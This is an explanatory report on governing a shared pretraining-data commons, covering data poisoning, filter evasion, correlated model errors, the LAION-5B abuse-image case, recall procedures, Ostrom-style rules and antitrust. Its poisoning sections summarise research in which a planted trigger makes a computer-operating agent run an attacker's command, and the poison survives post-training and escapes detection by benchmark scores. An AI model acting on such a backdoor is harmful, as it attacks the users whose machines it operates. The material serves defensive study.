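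Two experiments from 2026 included post-training and got opposite results. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) planted mild biases, such as a preference for Citroën over Renault. At the highest dose, 0.1 per cent of tokens, the poison shifted a 1.3-billion-parameter model's choices by 19 percentage points after pretraining, but only 2.6 points after ordinary post-training. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, still showed a shift of 7.4 points after post-training.

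Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor with much graver consequences: when a trigger appeared, an agent could run a command of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with poison again making up 0.1 per cent, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer. Each agent had 32 attempts at every test prompt. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the smallest model ran the command at least once on 13 per cent of prompts, the middle one on 52 per cent and the largest on 93 per cent. With the other kind, even the largest did so on only 10.5 per cent.

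So a dangerous backdoor can survive post-training, though this one used about 100 million poisoned tokens, over 200 times as many as the gibberish experiment. When Hu and colleagues used only about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in that experiment, the trigger still sometimes worked on the largest model. Ordinary post-training probably corrects a general bias about cars more readily than a rule about a rare cue, because it contains nothing related to the rule. Larger models retained less of the bias but more of the backdoor, but all of these models are tiny compared with today's leading ones, so it isn't safe to extrapolate from either trend.

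### Getting past the filters

Poison also has to reach the corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments that strangers leave under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. The software that turns pages into plain text preserved 71.9 per cent of their test comments, and 5.5 per cent of the pages that still carried one then passed the Olmo 3 filters:

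0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. The team estimates that getting 250 documents through would require posting on between 100,000 and a million pages, which automated posting could do. The researchers inserted the comments into saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, so the estimate doesn't account for some of the spam protection on live sites. Another developer's crawler and filters could also give a different figure. Poisoning through advertisements didn't work, because their content never appears in the extracted text.

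Graf and colleagues point out that open projects publish their cleaning tools, so an attacker can test a text against the filters before posting it. A members' archive could keep its poison detectors private, but outsiders then couldn't check them, just as they couldn't check secret hazard filters.

Poison can also lower a model's general quality without planting any backdoor. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained small models on text with different shares of poison and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The damage followed a power law:

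damage ≈ C × (share of poison)^a

In the simplest theory, the exponent a equals 2, so halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. To explain this, Halder and colleagues worked out a simplified statistical model in which rare examples carry much of the information. A single poisoned example can dominate what the model learns about a topic with few clean examples, but the clean examples outweigh it on a well-covered topic. In one typical setting, the exponent is 0.5 when clean examples are scarce and 1 when they are plentiful. Removing 99 per cent of the poison removes 90 per cent of the damage in the first case and 99 per cent in the second.

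It is still a hypothesis that this model applies to real language models, and the experiments used a larger share of poisoned data than a backdoor needs. But the theory fits Graf and colleagues' concern that attackers could more easily saturate the web text of a less widely spoken language. Curators with a limited budget for checking should spend more of it on thinly covered subjects and small languages than their share of tokens would suggest.

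### One corpus or ten

Suppose ten developers each clean their own data, and each misses a given attack 20 per cent of the time. On average, the attack affects two of their models. If the filters fail independently, the chance that all ten fail together is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If the developers instead pool their money to build a shared corpus whose filter misses the attack only 5 per cent of the time, the average falls to 0.5 models, but the chance that all ten are affected rises to 5 per cent.

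The one-in-ten-million figure is right only if the developers' filters fail independently, and they don't. Most developers draw on Common Crawl, so one poisoned page can reach them all, and many use similar cleaning rules. The middle column below assumes that one attack in ten gets past every filter because the filters share a weakness. Each developer misses about 11 per cent of the remaining attacks, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20 per cent.

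| | Ten corpora, independent filters | Ten corpora, one common weakness | One shared corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of affected models | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 89% | 72% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 1 in 10 million | 10% | 5% |

Even with this much overlap, separate corpora do worse on every measure. But all the numbers are invented, and the shared corpus does better only because its filter is assumed to be four times as good. If the shared corpus drew more than four times as many attacks because it was a more valuable target, the expected number of affected models would be higher than with separate corpora.

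The choice also depends on which outcome does the most harm. If one compromised model could cause a disaster, the chance that at least one is compromised matters most, and a well-defended shared corpus is safer. If users can switch to a sound model, or developers can use one company's model to check another's, the worst outcome is all ten failing at once.

### Models already make the same mistakes

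How much diversity a commons would destroy depends on how much there is now. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent for random guessing. On a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably agree more often than chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

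The errors of models that companies built separately overlap just as much on other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. In one of the classification tasks in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), two models both misclassified 52 per cent of the documents that at least one of them got wrong. The figure would have been about 13 per cent if their errors were unrelated.

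None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training data. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists overlapping web text as one possible cause, alongside similar architectures and training on human feedback. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) provides the most direct evidence, from experiments that varied whether decision systems shared training data. Sharing data reliably made the systems fail the same people more often, while building on the same pretrained model had mixed effects. But the data-sharing tests used standard fairness benchmarks, so they are evidence for the direction of the effect, but not for its size in a large language model.

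How much models' errors appear to overlap depends partly on which models are compared. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that OpenAI's models do not look correlated when compared only with one another, because the method attributes their shared errors to hard questions. Adding more varied models to the comparison makes the correlation appear. To track whether its members' models were growing more alike, a commons would need to include the same outside models in the comparison each year.

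Shared errors can do harm even if nobody poisons the data. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers, each using a language model picked at random to choose a quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3 per cent if the employers' choices were unrelated. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proves that a shared algorithm can lower the overall quality of hiring decisions even when it is more accurate than each employer's own method, because every employer overlooks the same good candidates. A shared quality filter that undervalued some dialect or profession could have a similar effect on every member's model.

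Developers also use models to evaluate other models, and this check is weaker when the models make similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, since it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. A company that uses a rival's model to look for faults in its own gets a less independent check if both learned from the same text.

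### What happened to LAION-5B

The best-documented failure of a shared training corpus was accidental and involved LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures that LAION compiled from Common Crawl. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, helped pay for it. LAION filtered out what illegal material it could find, but in 2021 one of its engineers wrote in a public chat that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

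In August 2022 someone reported an entry whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023), an engineer replied seven months later that the link was dead and that the team had removed it anyway.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) revealed the extent of the problem in December 2023. David Thiel, of the Stanford Internet Observatory, used software that compares image fingerprints with those of known abuse material, so nobody on his team had to look at the pictures. He found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. He considered this a significant undercount.

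LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December, the day before the report came out, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from the press with a day's notice, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. The withdrawal took only hours, compared with eight months for the repair. LAION checked its list of links against 16.2 million fingerprints from child protection organisations in Britain and Canada and removed 2,236 links, more than half of them probably dead. It released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. Users must now give their affiliation and accept conditions of use to get it.

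Two details of the repair would be useful to a text commons. LAION could run the check because it had fingerprinted all its images in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping in false ones. Anyone could compare the old list with the new one, so LAION hid which links were illegal by removing tens of millions of other suspicious entries at the same time. People with old copies can use the difference between the versions to clean them without learning which links were illegal. A commons could hide the hazardous documents it removes in the same way, though it would also lose a good deal of harmless text.

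The models were harder to deal with than the list. Stability AI said it had trained on a filtered subset, and that another company, Runway, had released the version of Stable Diffusion that worried Stanford most. That version stayed on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, until Runway removed it in the last week of August 2024. In ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the cleaned dataset and asked for the "tainted models" to be withdrawn too. By then it was too late to reach most copies. An official at the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had said in O'Brien and Hadero's (2023) *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures* that so many people had the model on their own computers that "we can't take that back."

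Openness helped here because Thiel could examine the list without permission. The same fault in a private dataset might never have come to light. But public access doesn't guarantee that anyone looks, and 16 months passed between the first user report and the withdrawal. NudeNet, a smaller image collection for training nudity detectors, had been on a public site for more than four years before the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected abuse images and similar material in it. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the collection, or used a detector trained on it. A commons would have to pay people to inspect its data.

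### Defences and what they cost

An independent mirror of a 10-trillion-token corpus would take up about 40 terabytes and cost only roughly $10,000 a year to store, at two cents per gigabyte a month. But like the mirrored DNA databases, the mirrors would copy poisoned data along with everything else. At least one should therefore lag several months behind, so that the curators can restore an earlier version. With this delay, an author who withdraws a text must wait longer for the last copy to be deleted.

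Signed versions protect the text on its way to members. The curators compute a fingerprint of each version and sign it with a secret key, and members check that their copy matches. This takes almost no computing, but somebody has to guard the key. Requiring three of five officers to sign would stop a single bribed or hacked employee from issuing a doctored version, but would also slow urgent corrections. If the commons shares links instead of text, it must also sign fingerprints of the linked content, because whoever takes over an abandoned web address can change what is there.

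A signature doesn't protect against poison that was already in the text when the curators signed it. Staged release gives them time to find it. As Graf and colleagues suggest, new text could wait three months while software compares each page with earlier snapshots and flags recently added passages. They also suggest removing comments or filtering them separately. Removing all comments would lose many useful answers from hobbyists and professionals, so separate filtering seems better. After the wait, a few volunteer members could train on the new version before everyone else. They would bear more risk and would probably want lower fees in return. The other members would work with slightly older text than their rivals.

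Using several curators reduces the chance that all the models fail together. Suppose two teams each prepare an edition of the data that misses an attack 5 per cent of the time, and five developers use each edition. If the teams' mistakes are independent, all ten models fail 0.25 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent if they shared one edition. However, the chance that at least one edition fails rises from 5 to almost 10 per cent, and the expected number of affected models stays at 0.5. The commons also pays for most of its curation twice, and members cannot compare their models as easily as they could with a single filter. The teams would have to use different methods and detectors, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that standard training seldom produces real diversity unless someone deliberately aims for it.

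Before each release, the curators would train the same model on the old and new versions of the corpus and look for a drop in quality. This would catch some problems that reading the text does not. Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model took about nine hours to train on four machines. With eight chips per machine, at $4 per chip-hour, that comes to around $1,200. Training a 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost closer to $75,000.

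Backdoors are much harder to catch this way. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general ability tests, compared with 58.3 for the clean model, so the poisoning couldn't be detected from the scores. The backdoor barely showed before post-training, and it was weakest in the smallest models, which a commons could most easily afford to test. The testers also wouldn't know the trigger. For a serious test, they would therefore need to post-train a model of several billion parameters and observe how it acts as an agent in many ordinary situations. Even a clean result would only rule out the triggers they happened to include.

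Since some poison will get through, the commons also needs a recall procedure. A confidential reporting channel with a one-week deadline for replies would have saved months in the LAION case. An on-call officer should have the power to suspend a version immediately, and researchers who find a fault should have a named person to tell before they tell the press. The commons can then use its version records to identify which members trained on the bad text. Mistaken suspensions would be expensive, since stopping a training run on 1,000 chips for a day wastes about $96,000 at $4 per chip-hour.

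Repairing a trained model costs far more. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average less than half a per cent of the way through training, so a developer who wanted to restart from a checkpoint without any poison would have to repeat nearly the whole run. For a 32-billion-parameter model, that would cost most of the $3.7 million needed for a full run. A checkpoint from 40 per cent of the way through would have been trained on about 100 poisoned documents, too few to plant the gibberish behaviour, and resuming from there on clean text would save around $1.5 million. It is unknown whether that would work for a more dangerous backdoor. Training the finished model further on clean text would be cheaper still, but a developer who didn't know the trigger couldn't confirm that the backdoor was gone.

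A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but recalling an open-weight model depends on the sites that host it and the people who have downloaded it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how users of the model-sharing site Civitai organised to save models imitating real people and upload them elsewhere after the site announced that it would ban them. Rebecca Portnoff of the child protection charity Thorn has proposed that hosting sites share fingerprints of harmful models, as they already do for abuse images. That would stop exact copies, but even a little further training changes a model's fingerprint.

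## Setting the rules for members, access and enforcement

Curators can recall a bad version of the data only if members have agreed in advance that someone may order a recall. Members also need to agree on fees, audits and filter thresholds. The usual starting point for such rules is Elinor Ostrom's eight design principles, which Garrido-Merchán restates for AI. Ostrom studied fisheries, irrigation systems and other resources from which a community can exclude people who break the rules. An expelled member of a data commons still has its copy of the data, so some of her principles carry over better than others.

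### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom's first principle is to define clearly both the resource and who may use it. A commons would admit companies and research institutions, list the subsidiaries and contractors that each membership covers, and issue logins to named people. The rules would also have to cover anything made from the text, such as a cleaned subset or a model's paraphrase. Otherwise, a member could pass on a rewritten copy. These boundaries are easy to enforce until a member downloads the corpus, after which they depend largely on that member's honesty.

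The second principle is that rules on what users take should match what they contribute and suit local conditions. Text doesn't need to be rationed the way a fishing catch does, so only contributions matter here. Fees could rise with the number of tokens a member trains on, with universities exempt. Each member could also owe some work, such as labelling examples for the filters or writing fresh test questions. The Genome Project limited how much of the genome a centre could reserve based on what it had already released. A commons could similarly withhold each new version from any member that had not delivered what it owed for the last one.

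Under the third principle, most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. A filter affects developers, the writers whose text it removes, and the public, which bears the risk if the filter lets too much through. Each group could hold a third of the seats on a council. A panel of specialists would draft the hazard definitions and thresholds, and the council would accept each draft or send it back with reasons. The council would not edit the drafts, since few of its members could safely see the examples behind them. This principle suits copied data fairly well, except that a vote to remove a document doesn't affect versions that members already have.

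Ostrom's fourth principle is monitoring by people who answer to the users. Farmers who share an irrigation canal can see a neighbour taking water out of turn, but outsiders can't see what a company feeds into a training run. The commons would therefore hire auditors, pay them from its own budget and rotate them every few years. Each member would declare what share of its training tokens came from the commons and which filters it ran on the rest. Auditors could check the token share much more reliably than the filters.

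The fifth principle is that penalties should start small and grow with the offence. A commons might use a scale like this one:

| Breach | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A late or incomplete declaration | Private warning and 30 days to correct it |
| Repeated failure to declare, or refusing an auditor | Public notice, loss of vote and of part of a deposit |
| Knowingly training on text that the rules exclude | Loss of the whole deposit and no new versions for a year |
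| Passing the corpus to outsiders | Expulsion and a claim for damages |

Garrido-Merchán rates penalties as one of the least developed parts of AI commons generally, because most commons can do little to a free-rider except exclude it. This is a judgement based on the literature rather than on measurements, but it fits the archives described earlier.

Sixth, users need a quick and cheap way to settle disputes. A commons could promise a first decision within 30 days and an appeal to people who neither wrote the rule nor investigated the case. GISAID's users had no such appeal. Disputed text should stay out of the corpus until the case is over, because curators can add a wrongly withheld document to the next version but can't recall copies of one they wrongly released.

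The seventh principle is that governments should not challenge the users' right to make their own rules. A village fishery may need only for the government not to interfere, but a group of rival AI companies would have to satisfy competition authorities. The commons should therefore have its own legal identity and seek the authorities' view before its rules take effect.

Ostrom's last principle is that large systems work best as smaller bodies nested inside bigger ones. National or language chapters could each curate their own text to a common minimum standard, much as the DNA sequence databases do. Data has the advantage that it can be copied, so every chapter can hold the full collection.

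### What an expelled member loses

A developer expelled from a data commons loses only future versions of the corpus, whereas an expelled fisher loses access to the fish. Suppose the current corpus is worth 100 units a year to a developer, and an old copy loses a tenth of its remaining value each year. After expulsion, the developer loses 10 units of value in the first year, 19 in the second and about 27 in the third. If membership takes up 15 units a year in fees and work, the developer saves 30 units over the first two years and loses 29. Expulsion leaves it worse off overall only in the third year, by which time it may have built a replacement.

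If the developer had to forfeit a deposit of 50 units, expulsion would leave it 45 units worse off after the first year instead of 5 units better off. But a deposit large enough to deter a leading developer could keep small ones out, so the amount would have to rise with the size of the company.

Contracts can also require former members to delete their copies. Mozilla Data Collective's *Terms of Service* (2025), which governs a data-sharing platform described below, requires this of users whose accounts the platform closes, unless the dataset's own licence allows otherwise. But deletion is hard to verify, and Chan and colleagues concede that their public trust could only threaten to act once it discovered a leak.

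The commons can more reliably withhold what a member has not yet received, such as warnings about poisoned pages, auditors' certificates, or time on shared computers. This supports Garrido-Merchán's argument that a commons is fragile if it pools only one ingredient of AI. A body that supplied both text and computing power could cut off the computing power, which members cannot download and keep.

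### Three proposals and a working platform

Under Chan and colleagues' proposal, the sole-supplier trust's trustees would have a legal duty to serve the public and would have to report regularly to the legislature. The trust's share of developers' revenue would go to funds for people whose work the models use or replace, much as a Canadian levy on cassettes and CDs funds artists. The trust could also require licensees to undergo audits or to limit how people can access their models.

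Chan and colleagues suggest three ways to get developers to train only on the trust's data. A law could require the trust's permission to train a commercial model on scraped text. A label like Fair Trade could mark compliant products, but it would help only if customers noticed it, cared about it and spent enough to cover the cost of complying. Or the trust could offer developers something better than they could get alone, such as expert curation, lower liability and access to text that isn't openly licensed.

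The label looks the weakest of these, since there is little sign that customers choose a chatbot by its training data. Chan and colleagues warned in 2023 that the trust would lose bargaining power if models learned to write good training data themselves. Developers now use such data heavily, so enforcement would have to rely mostly on the legal requirement. The proposal defers the decision on who sits on the board and sets no scale of penalties.

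The think tank Open Future has a less demanding approach. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, set out six principles for those who manage shared datasets:

1. Share as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions.
2. Be transparent about the data and document it.
3. Respect the choices of the people who created the data or whom it describes.
4. Protect the commons, including by making sure that some of the value it creates comes back.
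5. Maintain the quality of the data.
6. Establish a trusted institution and involve the community.

Developers could still use data from outside the commons. Tarkowski and Warso favour open access where it works and "gated" access elsewhere, where users identify themselves and the institution can track how they use the data. They worry most that rich companies take from shared resources and give nothing back. Some open licences require anyone who adapts a work to share the result on the same terms, but Tarkowski and Warso doubt that this requirement covers a model trained on the work. They point instead to Wikimedia Enterprise, a paid service that supplies Wikipedia's content to large commercial users. The Sharing Shift, a project of the Open Knowledge Foundation and France's national research centre, is trying to develop licences that contributors could enforce across borders.

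These six principles would help a founder write a charter, but they don't cover how much members should pay, who votes or what happens to members who cheat. Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy is better for finding such gaps. It lists five resources (data, computing power, models, shared knowledge such as benchmarks, and energy), and a founder can check how well an institution applies each of Ostrom's eight principles to each resource, which makes 40 checks in all. For example, the members of a data cooperative own it and vote on its rules, as in a credit union, but a large cooperative struggles to monitor its members and has no computers on which to use the data. The people a data trust serves may be able to leave it but not to instruct its trustees.

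The Mozilla Foundation (2026) launched Mozilla Data Collective in November 2025, committed up to $10 million to it, and turned it into a separate British company in May 2026. By then, more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets in more than 300 languages, including newspapers in Romansh and oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon. Each provider sets its own terms and can approve or refuse each request for access. The company planned to let providers charge for their data and keep the full price, and to charge buyers an additional 5 per cent fee.

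According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, Mozilla Data Collective reviews every organisation and dataset, and rejects copyrighted material that the uploader has no right to share, even if the uploader claims fair use. This gives the platform clear boundaries, but its enforcement is weaker. Its *Terms of Service* (2025) make each data provider responsible for pursuing anyone who breaks that provider's licence. Mozilla may monitor users and close their accounts, but is not obliged to do either. A small language community would probably struggle to take a large AI company to court.

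| | Who decides | What users owe | How the rules are enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data trust | Trustees acting for the public | A share of revenue, and a promise to use no other data | Checks on training, backed by contract or law |
| Open Future's principles | A trusted institution and its community | Some return to the commons, in money or another form | Gated access and monitoring of use |
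| Mozilla Data Collective | Each provider, for its own dataset | Whatever the provider asks, plus a planned 5 per cent fee | Legal action by the provider; Mozilla can close accounts |

Users and providers have no vote on the rules of Mozilla's platform. Mozilla can change the users' terms at its sole discretion, though it promises not to disadvantage providers unreasonably without their consent. The platform is closer to a well-run marketplace than to a members' archive, but it does show that many organisations will share data when they control the terms. A pretraining corpus, however, draws on millions of sites, so a commons couldn't let each owner approve every request.

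### Why a leading developer would join or stay out

Cheaper curation would help small developers most. If ten members split the €50 million a year that OpenWebSearch.EU estimated for a European web data service, each would pay €5 million. That is a modest sum for a leading company, which would still need its own staff to clean its private data.

Legal protection would be worth much more, but a commons could hardly afford to provide it. It would need $300 million to cover claims over 100,000 books at the rate of Anthropic's settlement. Licences would remove the risk for the works they covered. A law could go further by protecting any developer that trains on text the commons has cleared, though publishers would presumably want payment in return.

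Governments could also encourage developers to join by buying AI services only from members or reserving time on public supercomputers for them. One small country's contracts wouldn't sway a leading American developer, so several governments would have to act together. A regulator could offer a cheaper incentive by accepting the commons' records as proof that a member had met its disclosure duties for data from the commons.

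The most promising incentive for developers is text they can't get elsewhere. National libraries and public broadcasters hold large archives that they might entrust to a public-interest body but not to a single company. AI developers would probably pay for access to these archives, as subscribers did for Celera's genome data. This works only if the libraries and broadcasters don't also sell the same text separately.

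A leading developer has several reasons to stay out of the commons. It may believe, as xAI argues, that its data is part of its lead. If its declarations leaked, they could reveal its training methods, and the commons' records could help someone suing it. It would also have to wait for new versions to pass the safety checks and accept rules that its rivals helped write. If the corpus were open, it could get the text without joining. The developer with the best private data has the least to gain from joining, so the founders should expect its weaker competitors to join first.

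### Agreeing with rivals on what not to train on

American antitrust law prohibits some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, whatever the reason. Courts judge many other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared hazard filter would be hard to classify. It removes a danger, but it may also make every member's model worse at biology, and no member could then win customers by offering a better one.

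A lawsuit filed in California on 18 September 2026 shows how someone might challenge such a filter. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers accuse the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

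The plaintiffs object to companies privately agreeing to slow down, not to a company slowing down by its own choice. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. Public statements of support are fairly weak evidence of an agreement, because each executive might have reached the same view independently. Members of a commons would have signed written rules, so a plaintiff would only need to prove that the agreement was unlawful, not that it existed.

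A commons raises antitrust problems beyond its filters. If a commons negotiated licence fees for all the leading developers at once, publishers could accuse it of being a buyers' cartel. A sole-supplier trust would stop its users from buying text from anyone else. Competitors could learn from members' declarations what each member was planning to train.

The rules on such cooperation are currently unusually unclear. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, says the Biden administration withdrew the official guidelines on collaboration between competitors at the very end of its term. The two agencies asked for views on new guidance in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

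Amodei wrote in his essay that it would help if the government mediated the companies' talks or at least enabled them. AI companies have since asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability. Gold (2026) reports one attempt to legislate such an exemption in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and suggest other ways to structure safety talks.

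Supporters of some legal protection reply that fear of prosecution can stop useful cooperation even when it is legal. An article in Lawfare makes this argument and suggests copying an existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities should get special protection. One answer they could choose was that no exemption is needed, because existing antitrust principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The lawyer Evan Miller takes a similar view in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that companies already have more room for collective safety work than the debate suggests.

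A data commons probably doesn't need a broad antitrust exemption. It could describe its plans to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge them. It could also register as a joint research venture, if its work qualified. A court would then weigh the venture's benefits against its harms, and a successful plaintiff could recover only actual damages rather than the usual triple damages. Neither step would prevent a private lawsuit like the one in California.

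The rules should limit the filter to a narrow, published list of hazards and let any developer join on the same terms. Members should be free to filter more strictly, but should never discuss prices or release dates at the commons' meetings. Only the auditors should see individual declarations.

Ostrom's third principle, that users should make their own rules, conflicts here with antitrust law, because competitors voting on the limits of their own products is the arrangement most likely to look like a cartel. That is another reason to give developers only a third of the council seats and have independent specialists draft the filter. An optional filter would carry less legal risk than a binding one, but the developers most tempted to skip it would be free to.

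AI companies already share some safety and security information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, with data poisoning among the examples. In February 2026, the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged information about security flaws and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), under procedures designed to comply with antitrust law. The Forum also planned to try sharing with non-member companies.

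The Forum is reporting on its own work and gives no figures, so it's unclear how much members tell one another. Still, a commons could use a similar arrangement to warn members about poisoned pages. A shared filter would go further than the information-sharing agreement, because it would bind members to leave the same things out of their products.

### Members in rival states

Political rivalry makes membership rules even harder to set. Mozilla Data Collective requires its users to confirm that they are not restricted under trade sanctions, and the NIH has barred institutions in China and Russia from its controlled archives. An American commons might have to do the same, at least for hazardous material. But excluding Chinese companies would leave out some of the developers the commons most needs, because they make many of the strongest open-weight models, and filtering matters most for those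 models.

Giving everyone full access would create other dangers. The examples used to train a hazard filter could help a weapons programme, and members might suspect one another's governments of planting poisoned data or censoring text. Chan and colleagues also worry that a state could pressure its own national trust to remove inconvenient facts, or to approve data for an intelligence agency's model despite the privacy risk. They suggest giving the trust the kind of independence central banks have.

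Nested chapters could deal with part of this by sharing different things at different levels. All chapters could use the same format for document records, remove the same public test questions and exchange warnings about poisoned pages, since none of these requires much trust. Each chapter would keep its own examples of hazardous text and build its own filter. The common standard would specify what each filter must achieve, for instance that a model trained on the filtered text scores close to chance on an agreed hazard test.

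A government could still order removals from its own chapter's edition, but it couldn't change anyone else's, and members could compare editions to see what was missing. The arrangement would fail if a government ordered its chapter to keep hazardous text. The other chapters could stop recognising that edition as meeting the standard, but they couldn't prevent developers from training on it.

### Capture by large funders

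The companies best able to pay for a commons are also the ones it is supposed to constrain. Gifts from OpenAI and Anthropic equalled more than 80 per cent of Common Crawl's spending in 2023. A commons that relied so heavily on two members for funding would find it hard to suspend either of them.

One remedy is to cap each funder's share. If nobody could provide more than 10 per cent of a €50 million budget, the commons would need at least ten funders and would lose no more than €5 million if one left. There may not be ten developers willing to pay that much, so public money would probably have to fill the gap. Chan and colleagues propose reserving part of the trust's royalties for its running costs, so that it wouldn't depend entirely on the government.

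Votes should not be allocated by wealth. Garrido-Merchán warns that when members of an organisation vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own, the richest members tend to gain control. On a council of 15 with five seats for each group, developers voting together would need three outside votes to pass anything. But a large company can influence a council without a majority, for example by lending the commons its best engineers, funding the researchers who hold independent seats, or threatening to leave whenever it loses a vote.

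Chan and colleagues recommend that the trust disclose its funding, apply strict conflict-of-interest rules to board members and let outside civil society groups review its decisions. Fixing fees for several years would also weaken a member's threat to leave. Outsiders should watch for decisions that consistently favour one kind of member. For example, a large developer might want looser filters in its most profitable subjects, or audit rules so expensive that small competitors could not comply.

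### One contested filter, from complaint to appeal

Suppose a new version of the biology filter removes 40,000 documents about diseases of farm animals. A member that sells software to vets finds that its latest model is worse at recognising bird flu in chickens, and complains. A complaints officer who had no part in building the filter replies within a week and asks vetted reviewers to read a random sample of 400 of the removed documents. At 15 minutes each, this takes 100 hours.

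The reviewers judge 352 documents harmless. They judge the other 48 hazardous because these describe changes that could make a virus more dangerous. If the sample is typical, about 12 per cent of the 40,000 documents, or 4,800, are hazardous, though allowing for chance the number is probably between 3,500 and 6,100. So the complaint is largely justified, but the curators can't put all the documents back.

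The specialist panel proposes a second check, which catches 95 per cent of hazardous documents and clears 99 per cent of harmless ones. The check would restore about 34,800 harmless documents and 240 hazardous ones. The council approves it on day 30. Ten days later, a biosecurity researcher on the council appeals, arguing that some members publish their models' weights and that nobody could recall the 240 documents once members had them.

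An appeal board of three people who work for neither the commons nor any member hears the appeal. All 40,000 documents stay out during the appeal. The board asks which of the cleared documents are most likely to be dangerous, and a second sample has hazards in 4 per cent of its laboratory papers but in none of its farm manuals and vaccination guides. The difference is large enough to treat the two groups separately, though a sample can't prove that all the manuals and guides are safe.

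On day 75, the board restores about 30,000 manuals and guides to the main corpus. It puts the remaining documents, about 5,000 laboratory papers, in a restricted collection, which the veterinary company may use if it keeps its model's weights private and accepts an audit. The commons publishes the reasons for the decision and the document counts, but not the papers.

The company gets most of what it asked for, but too late for any model it has already started to pretrain. An open-weight developer would be refused the laboratory papers, no matter how good its veterinary product was, because it could not keep its weights private.

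## Whether sharing data would ease the race between developers

A shared corpus would give developers one less thing to compete over. Whether that would slow the race depends on how much of a leading developer's advantage comes from pretraining data and on how companies behave when they are more evenly matched.

### How much of the lead comes from data

Over the past few years, better data has probably improved pretraining efficiency more than better model design has. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published model recipes with public corpora from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. Over those six years, better corpora cut the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

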